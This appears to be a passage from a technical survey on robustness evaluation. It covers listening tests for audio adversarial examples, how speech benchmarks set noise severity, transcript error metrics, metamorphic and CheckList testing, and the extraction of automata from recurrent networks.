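| chose the original as more natural | 50% expected | 66% | 82% |
| judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Masking made a large difference. Listeners who heard the masked clips alone did not find them significantly noisier than unaltered ones, but those who could compare them with the originals told them apart at a rate better than chance. Qin and colleagues also made clips that still fooled the recogniser after a simulation of playing them in a room. This required larger changes, and listeners reported noise in 83% of these clips, compared with 6% of the unaltered clips in that test.

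Online listening tests are weak evidence that a change is inaudible, because researchers cannot control the listeners' equipment or hearing. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that claims of inaudibility require tests in a soundproof room with controlled headphones. In its own online test, listeners judged only whether the recordings were plausible.

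Schönherr and colleagues used a soundproof room. In one test, 27 people rated altered clips of speech, music and birdsong against the originals, from 0 to 100, after three others were excluded for failing the test's standard checks. The originals scored close to 100 almost every time. The altered clips usually scored lower, although masking raised their scores significantly. The masked versions often scored above 80 for only one recording, which was of birdsong.

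In the other test, 22 people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original sentences and 12.61% for the altered ones. Even the originals were hard for them, because none were native speakers and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Although people could hear the changes, they understood the same words, and nobody made out the sentence that the recogniser transcribed.

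Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, found a similar split with one-second recordings of commands such as "yes" and "stop". They used changes designed to work on any recording of a given command. Earlier work had treated a distortion below -32 dB as acceptable, and about 90% or more of their altered commands met this limit. Eighteen people took an ABX test, in which they heard the original and the altered clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

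| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| quiet | 97.2% |
| medium | 91.7% |
| loud | 55.6% |

The result for loud clips is consistent with guessing, but each row is based on only 36 answers. The 95% interval for loud clips runs from 38% to 72%, so people may have heard some of the changes.

The limit of -32 dB failed for quiet and medium clips because it compares only the loudest moments of the clip and the distortion. A spoken command fills only part of a one-second clip, and a change that is hard to hear during the word can be obvious in the near silence around it. Vadillo and Santana therefore measured the word and the background separately, using average instead of peak levels. In the background, about half of the distortions were above -20 dB. One clip on the web page for *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* has a distortion of -32 dB on the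 usual measure and -7 dB on theirs.

The commands remained easy to recognise. Listeners named the wrong one in 13 of 216 cases, and 9 of those errors were on unaltered clips. Although people can hear these changes, they are valid for testing whether a recogniser gets the words right, and are invalid only if the test is about attacks that nobody notices.

Vadillo later told the University of the Basque Country that researchers are still looking for a formula for hearing, and that different types of audio will probably need different formulas.

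### How benchmarks set the severity

Speech benchmarks mostly use changes that anyone can hear. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which covers language models that accept sound as input, defines robustness as consistent behaviour while the task-relevant meaning stays the same. This definition doesn't depend on whether a change is audible, but the evaluator still has to decide how much noise can be added without changing that meaning.

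Shah and colleagues built a bank of 114 perturbations, most of them with four levels of severity:

| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| added noise, SNR | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
| time for echoes in a room to fade | 0.27 s | 0.58 s | 0.99 s | 1.33 s |
| faster speech | 1.25× | 1.5× | 1.75× | 2× |
| slower speech | 0.875× | 0.75× | 0.625× | 0.5× |
| higher pitch, in octaves | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

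(The main text gives 10 to 40 dB for environmental noise.) The rows have no common unit, so level 2 of one change need not be as hard as level 2 of another. To average across them, Shah and colleagues divide the increase in errors by the estimated loss of quality, which gives more weight to errors on recordings that lost less quality. The weights depend heavily on which quality score is used. With DNSMOS, an error on slightly slowed speech would count 6.7 times as much as an error under white noise at 0 dB. With PESQ, the two errors would count about the same, and with the average of the two scores, the error on slowed speech would count twice as much.

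The choice of perturbations also affects which system looks robust. Whisper large-v2 had the lowest weighted error increase on noise, accents and other ordinary changes, at 13.0, compared with 42.4 for the large wav2vec 2.0 model. But under adversarial changes fitted to each recording, Whisper's word error rate rose by 53.6 points, compared with 31.1 for wav2vec.

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 also set severity with physical quantities. *SQuTR* (2026), which tests spoken search queries, mixes in recorded noise at four grades defined by SNR. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses noise from 20 to 0 dB and three ranges of reverberation, and describes all of its changes as "content-preserving". *VocalBench-DF* (2025) adds hesitant speech at mild, medium and severe settings. The longest pauses, for example, last 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds respectively.

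For other changes, a physical scale makes little sense. The difference between a Scottish and a Welsh accent, for example, can't be measured in decibels. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on the telephone, combines different accents and caller behaviour with line faults and eight noisy settings, including an airport gate and a crying baby. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) groups its recordings by emotion, accent, background sound and type of conversation. *VCB Bench* (2025) compared several variations with a control group and found that echo, altered speed and elderly voices reduced performance the most. The score of one model, GLM-4-Voice, fell from over 80 to below 40. Grammatical errors and mispronunciations, which alter what the speaker says, had fairly mild effects.

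Tests with named conditions show where a system fails, but they give no budget that another evaluator could reuse on different material. A compromise is to change one factor at a time. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) pairs each clean recording with a version with room echoes added. The echoes raised the word error rates of five Whisper models by 2.31 to 15.50 points, and the largest model's rose least. In *FFASR* (2026), systems within 2 points of each other on speech close to the microphone differed by more than 20 points once reverberation and noise were added. *FFASR* also compared simulated echoes with measurements in a real office lab. The error rates agreed to within about 1.7 points, so simulation was good enough at that site.

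However, a physical scale does not guarantee equal difficulty. *Back to Basics* (2026) applied a perturbation it calls "noise gap" to conversations in several languages, and the error rate rose by 10.3% for Chinese and by 121.0% for Korean. As reverberation increased, errors on the worst-affected recordings also grew faster than the average, so reporting only the average would hide the recordings that became unusable.

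### When people can no longer hear the answer

Few of these benchmarks check whether a person could still give the correct answer at the highest severity. *MSI-Bench* (2026) did, in a task where the needed information comes from a background speaker while another person talks in the foreground. It mixed the same 96 cases at seven SNRs and gave them to three people as well as to the models.

| Background relative to foreground | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
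|---|---|---|
| +8 dB | 98.5% | 62.5% |
| -8 dB | 15.5% | 15.6% |

At +8 dB, the 36-point gap consists of real failures, because people could hear the answer. At -8 dB, the model did as well as people, but only because hardly anyone could hear the background speaker. A benchmark that averaged over all seven levels would mix model errors with cases that have no recoverable answer. These limits apply only to this task, because a competing voice and a steady hiss at the same SNR are not equally hard to listen through.

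When noise or silence removes the answer from a recording, a model should say so. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged 44.4% of its misses at +8 dB but only 6.2% at -8 dB, where it should have done so most often. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) includes this in its test, which adds noise from 20 to -20 dB or silences 20% to 100% of a recording. It treats refusal as the desired response at -20 dB and at full silence. Refusal is clearly right for a fully silenced recording, but *AnchorPrompt* concedes that some questions may still be answerable at -20 dB.

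The point at which a change affects the label also depends on the task. Noise may hide a speaker's mood before it hides the words. For this reason, the noise test in *AudioJudge* (2025), which examines models as judges of speech, left out tasks that depend on more than the words.

### Measuring errors in the transcript

A transcript is rarely just right or wrong, so the evaluator also needs a distance for the output. The standard choice is the word error rate (WER), which is the edit distance in words between the transcript and a correct reference, divided by the length of the reference:

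$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. The WER can exceed 100% if the system inserts many words. Under heavy noise, the smallest models in *FFASR* began to insert words that were not in the speech.

WER has the same weakness as edit distance on inputs. Suppose the speaker says "do not stop the pump".

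| Transcript | Wrong words | WER |
|---|---|---|
| do not stop a pump | 1 | 20% |
| do now stop the pump | 1 | 20% |

The first error is harmless, while the second reverses the instruction. Carlini and Wagner required their attack to produce a specific false sentence for a similar reason. Making a system write "test sentense" instead of "test sentence" counts as an error but does little to help an attacker.

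*Semantic Distance* (2021), from Facebook AI, now Meta, proposed comparing meanings instead. The method uses RoBERTa as its sentence encoder $e$ and subtracts the cosine similarity of the reference $r$ and the transcript $h$ from 1:

$$\mathrm{SemDist}(r,h)=1-\cos\big(e(r),e(h)\big).$$

The paper reports that SemDist worked well for tasks such as recognising what a user wants or finding names in a request. A follow-up, *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (2021), compared four versions of the metric that differ in their language model and in how they extract the vectors. It multiplies the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. SemDist can give less weight to an error such as "a" in place of "the". But because sentence encoders often miss negation, it may also give a low distance when "do not stop the pump" is transcribed as "do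 now stop the pump".

Some recent benchmarks instead measure whether the transcript was good enough for its purpose. *SQuTR* checks whether a spoken query still finds the right documents. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), on voice assistants for banking and finance, compares WER with an exact-match score. Average WER rose from 6.0% for clean recordings to 12.9% over a telephone line and 28.6% when several disturbances occurred together. Across systems, the overall correlation between WER and exact match was -0.93, so a system with fewer wrong words usually had more exact matches.

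For Scottish speakers the correlation was only -0.29, largely because one system's WER was much higher for them. A company could usually choose a system well by WER alone, but for Scottish customers it would also have to check the exact matches.

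## Writing rules for changes that keep the label

An evaluator can list the kinds of change to allow instead of limiting how far a text or recording may move from the original. Someone who believes that "movie" and "film" are interchangeable in reviews can swap them in thousands of texts and expect every label to stay the same. A rule can also describe a change that should alter the label in a known way. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make its label more positive.

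Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They introduced it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to look up. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write each rule as an implication. If a relation holds between two inputs, another must hold between the outputs:

$$R_{\text{in}}(x,x')\;\Rightarrow\;R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

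For a program that squares numbers, the rule could be that $x'=-x$ implies $f(x')=f(x)$. If the program returns 9 for 3 and 8 for -3, a tester can tell it has a bug without knowing what 3 squared is. For text, the rule could be that if $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$, both get the same label. But paraphrasing isn't exact the way flipping a sign is, so when the model gives $x$ and $x'$ different labels, the model may have made a mistake or the paraphrase may have changed the meaning.

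For text, then, the evaluator has to test the rule before testing the model:

1. Write the rule and state what should happen to the label.
2. Apply it to a sample of real inputs.
3. Have people read the results and mark the cases where the expected label is wrong.
4. If there are too many, discard the rule or add a condition that excludes them, and take a new sample.
5. Run the model on every input the rule covers and count the unexpected answers.

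### Rules proposed by a program

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, automated the first step. Their program translates a sentence $x$ into French or Portuguese and back, which produces paraphrases $x'$ along with their probabilities. It scores each one by

$$S(x,x')=\min\left(1,\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right).$$

A sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, so raw paraphrase probabilities are not comparable between sentences. Dividing each one by the probability of getting the original sentence back corrects for this. The program treats a paraphrase as equivalent if the resulting score is at least 0.0008, a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set using crowd workers' judgements.

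When a paraphrase changes the model's answer, the program turns the difference between the two sentences into a candidate rule. It keeps the rules that, by its own scoring, produce equivalent sentences at least 90% of the time. From these it picks a small set that causes many errors with little overlap. People then accept or reject each rule.

The table shows some of the results. A "flip" is a correct answer that becomes wrong when the rule is applied, and the table gives flips as a share of all correct answers.

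| Rule | Task | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | questions about photographs | 3.9% |
| "color" → "colour" | questions about photographs | 2.2% |
| "?" → "??" | questions about a paragraph | 3% |
| "movie" → "film" | sentiment of film reviews | 2% |
| "is" → "was" | sentiment of film reviews | 4% |

Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote their own rules and then judged 20 rules from the program. Their own rules flipped 3.0% of the correct answers about photographs and 3.3% of the correct sentiment labels. The program's rules that they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, respectively. Judging rules also took them less time than writing them.

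On average, they accepted 17.32 of the 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.69 of the 20 for questions about photographs. One rule that people rejected replaced "on" with "in". This preserves the meaning of "What is on the background?", but it turns "What is on?" into "What is in?", and the model's answer changed from "Lights" to "The television". Part of the gap is probably due to the task, because changing "is" to "was" alters a sentence's meaning but rarely whether a film review is positive, while changing one preposition can change the answer to a question about a photograph.

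Ribeiro and colleagues also used the most widely accepted rules to alter sentences, then added these to the training data. The error rate on such sentences fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for photographs and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy.

A rule that keeps the label 90% of the time can still produce a misleading test. Suppose an evaluator applies such a rule to 1,000 inputs, and the model changes its answer on 4% of the 900 valid results and on half of the 100 invalid ones. The test reports 36 real errors and 50 false ones, so 58% of the reported failures are false. Invalid changes are overrepresented among the failures because changing the meaning of an input can change its correct answer. An evaluator therefore needs people to read a sample of the reported failures as well as a sample of all the changed inputs.

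### How exceptions shrink a rule

Replacing "what" with "which" seems harmless in "What color is the tray?" but turns "What is he doing?" into the ungrammatical "Which is he doing?". Ribeiro and colleagues use this example to explain why their program also proposes narrower rules that include the neighbouring words.

Even ten of their example questions show the drawback of narrowing. In five of them, a noun follows "what", and two of those five ask about a colour. The other five are questions like "What is he doing?" and "What did Tesla develop in 1887?".

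| Rule | Questions it changes | Questions that keep their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "What" → "Which" | 10 | 5 |
| "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 5 | 5 |
| "What color" → "Which color" | 2 | 2 |

The second version looks safe on these ten, but it also turns "What time is it?" into "Which time is it?". An evaluator can exclude "time", but then also has to exclude "use" because of "What use is a ladder?". Each exception makes the rule more reliable but removes inputs from the test, so the test misses any errors the model makes on them. The third version avoids the problem but covers only questions about colour. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that context can make rules very specific, and they use word classes such as "noun" to keep them somewhat general.

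The evaluator also can't be sure of finding every exception. If people read 100 of the rule's results and find no errors, the rule's error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That is as large as several of the flip rates in the earlier table.

### Writing the whole sentence

An evaluator who writes the whole sentence knows the context in advance. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method that relies partly on this. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" comes with a list of fillers for each slot, and a program generates every combination. "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the flight" both come from this template, and both are negative.

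CheckList has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, and the sentences are usually generated from templates. An invariance test changes a real text in a way that should not change the answer. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. Users combine these tests with a list of language skills, such as handling negation, names and the order of events, to decide what to test.

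The next table gives failure rates in percent for three commercial sentiment services in late 2019 and for RoBERTa, a research model trained on film reviews. All but the last two rows start from real tweets about airlines.

| Test | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swap two neighbouring letters | same | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| replace a place name | same | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
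| add a negative sentence | not more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | not negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | not negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |

The services are long out of date, but the results still show that a model can score well on ordinary tests and fail many of these. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of real film reviews containing a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the sentences like the one in the last row. A failure rate can also reflect a mismatch between the test and the model. BERT and RoBERTa failed over 80% of the sentences that should be neutral, such as "The company is Australian", but their training data contained only positive and negative labels.

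Even for a template, someone has to decide the right answer. In one test, a model must label "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?" as duplicates. RoBERTa failed every such pair, though some readers might also see a difference. The right answer also depends on the task. In duplicate detection, a pair of duplicate questions should remain duplicates if a tester replaces the same name in both, but not if the tester replaces it in only one.

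In a user study, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating, those given the list of skills found 5.5, and those also given the templates found 6.2. The averages are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list. The templates mainly increased the number of sentences per test, from about 5 to 198.

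### What happened when language models applied the rules

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 rules for language tasks. The same change can have different expected results in different tasks. For example, changing the tense should leave the sentiment of a text unchanged, but should change the answer to a question. The researchers ran 36 of the rules on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. A program made simple changes such as typing errors, and Hermes 2 did most of the complicated rewriting.

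On average, 18% of the tests violated the rule, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual rules. Cho and colleagues then read 967 of the violations and judged 62% to be real errors by the model. (Their introduction gives 937 violations and about 60%.) The most common cause of false alarms was a rule that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one misspelling rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?". Others came from comparing the answers, since a program may not recognise that two differently worded replies both mean "unknown".

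Repeating a test doesn't filter out bad rewrites. Cho and colleagues ran each failing test ten times and found that 21% of the real errors recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. The altered text stays the same in every run, so a model that responds sensibly to its new meaning will repeatedly violate the rule.

A model can also pass a test by satisfying the rule even though its answer to the original input is wrong. This happened in about 27% of all tests.

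The three models are several generations old, so the 18% is weak evidence about current ones. False alarms may well matter more for better models, which make fewer real errors but will still change their answers when a bad rewrite changes the meaning. False alarms would then make up a larger share of the failures the test reports. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a paper on the software behind these tests, still names the lack of automated oracles as a key challenge.

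### Program code

Renaming a variable in a program is a little like replacing a word with a synonym, but the programming language defines exactly which names refer to the same variable. A tool can therefore change every `total` that refers to that variable to `sum_1` and leave other uses of the word unchanged.

This rule has exceptions too. If the new name is already in use, two variables may merge into one. In Python, a call can name its arguments, as in `area(width=3, height=2)`, so renaming `width` inside the function breaks the call. But the tester can find such mistakes by running the program's tests before and after the change, instead of reading thousands of altered programs.

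Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include, and no method can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. For any program $P$, we can write a program $Q$ that runs $P$, discards its output and then prints 0. $Q$ behaves like a one-line program that prints 0 if and only if $P$ eventually stops. A method that could always decide whether two programs behave alike could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

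That result concerns arbitrary pairs of programs. One can still prove that a particular change, such as giving a local variable an unused name in a simple language, always preserves behaviour. If an evaluator tests only with such changes, the rules are as reliable as the sign flip for squares.

The proof covers only the program's behaviour. Renaming variables keeps the label if the task is to decide whether a program crashes on some input, but changing `total` to `sum_1` may well lower the correct rating if the task is to rate readability.

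### DNA and proteins

A gene is a sequence of four bases, written A, C, G and T. Cells read it in groups of three, called codons, and each codon stands for one amino acid, the building blocks of proteins, or for "stop". There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so many substitutions leave the protein unchanged. The codon table shows which ones. For GAG, which stands for glutamic acid, the nine possible substitutions give:

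| New codon | Stands for | Protein |
|---|---|---|
| GAA | glutamic acid | unchanged |
| GAC, GAT | aspartic acid | one amino acid differs |
| AAG | lysine | one amino acid differs |
| CAG | glutamine | one amino acid differs |
| GTG | valine | one amino acid differs |
| GCG | alanine | one amino acid differs |
| GGG | glycine | one amino acid differs |
| TAG | stop | cut short |

All nine single-base substitutions in a codon are one edit from the original, but their effects differ. At one codon in the gene for beta-globin, part of the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changing GAG to GTG causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit the change from both parents, while changing GAG to GAA leaves the protein as it was. Across all codons that stand for an amino acid, about a quarter of single substitutions have no effect on the protein. Insertions and deletions are usually worse,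 because adding or losing one base shifts the reading of every codon after it. Losing three neighbouring bases keeps the later codons intact, so a deletion at edit distance 3 can do less damage than one at distance 1.

The codon table gives the exact protein that a coding sequence describes, but it can't determine whether a person is healthy. In the human gene SMN2, a change from C to T leaves the amino acid the same but causes cells to skip a section of the gene in most copies of its message. Most of the resulting protein is defective. A rule that allows every substitution that preserves the amino acid would be right for a model that predicts protein sequences, but wrong for one that predicts how much working protein a cell makes.

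For changes that do alter the protein, biologists estimated a similarity measure from data. In 1992, Steven and Jorja Henikoff lined up matching stretches of related proteins and counted how often one amino acid stood where another protein had a different one. Their BLOSUM scores compare this count with what chance would produce:

$$s(a,b)\approx 2\log_2\frac{\text{observed frequency of the pair }a,b}{\text{frequency expected by chance}}.$$

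In BLOSUM62, the most widely used version, glutamic acid and valine score -2, which means they replace each other about half as often as expected by chance. Glutamic acid and lysine score +1, which means they replace each other about 1.4 times as often as expected by chance. The sickle-cell mutation replaces glutamic acid with valine. Replacing it with lysine at the same position causes haemoglobin C disease, which is usually much milder.

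The Henikoffs could learn from natural selection, which had removed many of the changes that stopped a protein from working. But the scores are averages over many proteins and positions, so a swap's score can overstate or understate the harm it does in a particular place. "What" and "which" posed the same difficulty, though biologists can settle a single case by making the altered protein and measuring what it does.

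### Training on unrealistic changes

Checking every altered input takes time, so it would help if training on quick, unchecked changes also protected a model against realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this on text, traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and malicious Windows programs in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

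DeepWordBug made the unrealistic changes to text by garbling letters, as in "pKorly executed comedy". PGD made the unrealistic changes to traffic and programs. It is a repeated version of the gradient method for images, and it changes the numbers that describe the traffic or program without checking whether the result could exist. The table gives accuracy in percent under a realistic attack.

| Data | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic changes | Trained on realistic changes |
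|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| news | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| malicious programs | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic changes worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnets, helped a little for text and did almost nothing for malicious programs. (The paper's discussion gives 99.70% for botnets instead of 100%.) Generating more unrealistic changes made no difference, even when Dyrmishi and colleagues trained for up to four times as long on text and used 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 for malicious programs.

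Traffic data must satisfy certain equations. For instance, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of PGD's examples met these constraints and all of FENCE's did, but both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one network port. A model that learns not to rely too heavily on that feature resists both attacks, which explains the result for botnets.

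For malicious programs, the two kinds of attack changed different features. AIMED edits the program file and runs the result in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to check that it still works. Each example took 45 seconds on average, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, whose examples all satisfied a written list of constraints on the features. Training on these examples gave an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below ordinary training. The list described some of what a working program requires, but MoEvA2's changes were different from AIMED's.

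The text results are harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues count TextFooler as realistic because they think synonym swaps meet the four conditions set by Morris and colleagues. But Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler often changed the meaning and introduced grammatical errors. The 2022 study checked realism with LanguageTool, which flagged 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's, but this tool misses many errors. A reader could easily tell that "pKorly executed comedy" is negative, but might hesitate over "faintly executed comedy", one of TextFooler's changes. So the "unrealistic" changes may have preserved the label more reliably than the "realistic" ones. The comparison shows that training on garbled letters gives limited protection against word swaps, but it doesn't show how well that training protects against word swaps that people have checked.

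Rules had exceptions in all of these fields, which differ mainly in how an evaluator can find the exceptions. An evaluator can check a single case with little effort by running a program or looking up a codon, and so can apply a broad rule and discard the bad results. Text has no such check, so the evaluator has to choose between a rule narrow enough to trust and a broad one whose results people have to read. Rules reduce that work, because people can judge a rule from a sample instead of reading every altered text. Rules still depend on an oracle for the label, as the SMN2 gene and the renamed variable show.

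## Extracting rules from a trained network

An evaluator who can't write down the rules for a task may still have a neural network that does the task well. In rule extraction, a program gives the network many strings, records its answers or its internal numbers, and tries to build a DFA that behaves the same way.

Wang and colleagues see two uses for the extracted DFA. It can serve as the missing oracle, since it labels strings quickly and without human help. An evaluator can also analyse it in place of the network. A program can compute the exact distance from any string to the nearest string that the DFA labels differently, which nobody can do in general for a network.

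Each use needs its own check. A DFA that replaces the network in an analysis has to reproduce the network's answers, including the wrong ones. Fidelity measures how well it does so. For a network $f$, an extracted rule $r$ and a set of test strings $X$,

$$F(f,r)=\frac{|\{x\in X: f(x)=r(x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

A DFA that serves as an oracle has to label strings correctly, and high fidelity to the network is no evidence that it does. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained BERT on parity, which depends on whether a count of symbols is odd or even. BERT labelled 50.1% of the strings correctly, about the same as guessing. The extracted DFA agreed with BERT on 99.6% of the strings, so it labelled at most 50.5% of them correctly. Half the test strings belonged to the language, so a network that accepted every string would produce similar figures, and a DFA with one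 state could copy that network perfectly.

Testing a network against a DFA extracted from it is therefore nearly circular. The test would never find an error if the DFA matched the network perfectly, and when an imperfect DFA disagrees with the network, either could be wrong.

The test becomes useful if the DFA is more accurate than the network, which can happen on long strings. A network's hidden state may drift a little with every symbol until it is in the wrong region. A DFA can't drift this way because it is always in exactly one of its states. On short strings of grammar 3, the DFA that Wang and colleagues extracted from an Elman network had a fidelity of 1.00, and the network was almost always right. An Elman network failed their robustness test on nearly all accepted strings of length 200, but a DFA with the correct five states would have made no mistakes at any length. But that test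 used the true DFA as the oracle, so the results don't show how well an extracted one would have done.

### Clustering the hidden states

Wang and colleagues extracted their DFAs in four steps:

1. Run the trained network on every string in a dataset and save its hidden state after each symbol.
2. Sort the saved hidden states into $K$ clusters with k-means. This method assigns each hidden state to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton.
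3. For each cluster and symbol, count which cluster the network moved to next, and keep only the frequent transitions.
4. Merge states that behave identically, which gives the smallest DFA with the same behaviour.

In an invented example, a network for grammar 1 (strings with no 0) has a single number as its hidden state. With $K=3$, the clusters might lie around 0.9 (A), 0.2 (B) and 0.05 (C), and the counts might be as follows.

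| From | reads 0 | reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (start, accepting) | 50 times to B | 48 times to A, 2 to B |
| B (rejecting) | 40 times to C, 3 to B | 37 times to B, 5 to C |
| C (rejecting) | 61 times to C | 58 times to C, 4 to B |

Keeping the most frequent transition in each cell gives a DFA with three states. No string leads from B or C back to A, so B and C both reject whatever comes next. The last step merges B and C, which gives the two-state DFA for this grammar.

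The merging relies on a theorem by Myhill and Nerode, which *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to explain what a state is. Two string beginnings share a state if adding the same continuation to both always produces strings with the same label. Beginnings that meet this condition form a group. A DFA for a language needs one state for each group, and no DFA exists if there are infinitely many groups.

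Clustering assumes that the network keeps the hidden states for different groups in separate regions. If $K$ is too small, some clusters combine hidden states that should be separate. A larger $K$ does less harm because the last step can merge the extra clusters.

### How often clustering found the right automaton

For each grammar and type of network, Wang and colleagues combined ten random initialisations of the hidden layer with every $K$ from 3 to 15, which made 130 extractions. They counted an extraction as successful if the DFA labelled every test string correctly. For second-order networks, the success rate ranged from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1, and averaged 75% across the seven grammars.

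The 50% figure is partly a result of the design, because Grammar 3 needs five states and the 20 extractions with $K$ set to 3 or 4 could not succeed. The accuracy of the extracted DFAs rose with $K$, and the random initialisation made almost no difference once $K$ was large enough.

The researchers could identify the successful extractions because they knew the grammar. An evaluator without an oracle can only compare the extracted DFAs with one another. Correct ones all reduce to the same smallest DFA, while faulty ones often differ. But if the network has learned a wrong rule, repeated extractions may agree on that rule too.

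For the harder grammars, 5 and 6, only second-order networks and MI-RNN yielded correct DFAs. (In one passage of their comparative study, Wang and colleagues say that only second-order networks did so for grammar 5.) The LSTM and GRU networks had reached 100% accuracy on the training strings, so the errors in their DFAs may come from the extraction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates in these networks can distinguish hidden states that lie close together, whereas k-means puts such states in one cluster.

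For grammar 2, DFAs extracted from Elman networks had an accuracy close to 100%, but only about 10% of the DFAs were correct. High accuracy is easy to reach because the grammar accepts only 7 of the 32,764 strings with 2 to 14 symbols. A DFA that rejected every string would label 99.98% of them correctly.

To measure fidelity on networks with imperfect training data, Wang and colleagues gave four training strings the wrong label and extracted one DFA from each network, using $K=20$. All the networks still labelled at least 99% of the clean strings correctly.

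| Grammar | Second-order | Elman | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For MI-RNN on grammar 7, the DFA and the network disagreed on 60% of the strings. Wang and colleagues conclude that MI-RNN is sensitive to wrong labels. But the network still classified almost all the strings correctly, so the wrong labels seem to have affected the extraction much more than the classification. The DFA's fidelity to the network improved as $K$ increased towards 30. These are single trials, but they show that an accurate network can yield a DFA that is useless for analysing it.

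### Extraction by asking questions

Dana Angluin's $L^*$ algorithm, published in 1987, learns a DFA without using hidden states. It uses membership queries, which check whether a particular string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, which check whether the current DFA is correct. If the DFA is wrong, the equivalence query must return a string that the DFA misclassifies.

Suppose the language is grammar 4, which rejects any string containing 000. The algorithm asks about the empty string, 0 and 1. All three belong to the language, so its first guess is a DFA that accepts everything. An equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. The algorithm then tries different endings after different beginnings:

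| Beginning | add nothing | add 0 | add 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The four rows differ, so the DFA needs at least four states. To find where a symbol leads, the algorithm adds it to a beginning and looks at the new row. The row for 01 is the same as the row for the empty string, so a 1 after a single 0 leads back to the start. Filling in the other transitions the same way gives the correct DFA.

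A program can answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, since nobody can run the network on every possible string. Zhang and colleagues describe how Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav handled them in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They divided the network's hidden states into regions and used these to build a second, rougher automaton to compare with the $L^*$ automaton, since two automata are easy to compare exactly. When the two give different results for a string, running the network on it shows which one is wrong. The program then either corrects the $L^*$ automaton or divides the hidden states more finely. The process stops when the two automata are equivalent, although both could still differ from the network in the same way.

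The number of queries grows with the alphabet, because $L^*$ must determine where every symbol leads from every state. With ten states and three endings, two symbols require about 60 queries. A vocabulary of 50,000 words would require 1.5 million, and any counterexample would add more. Wang and colleagues consider the method effective only for small alphabets.

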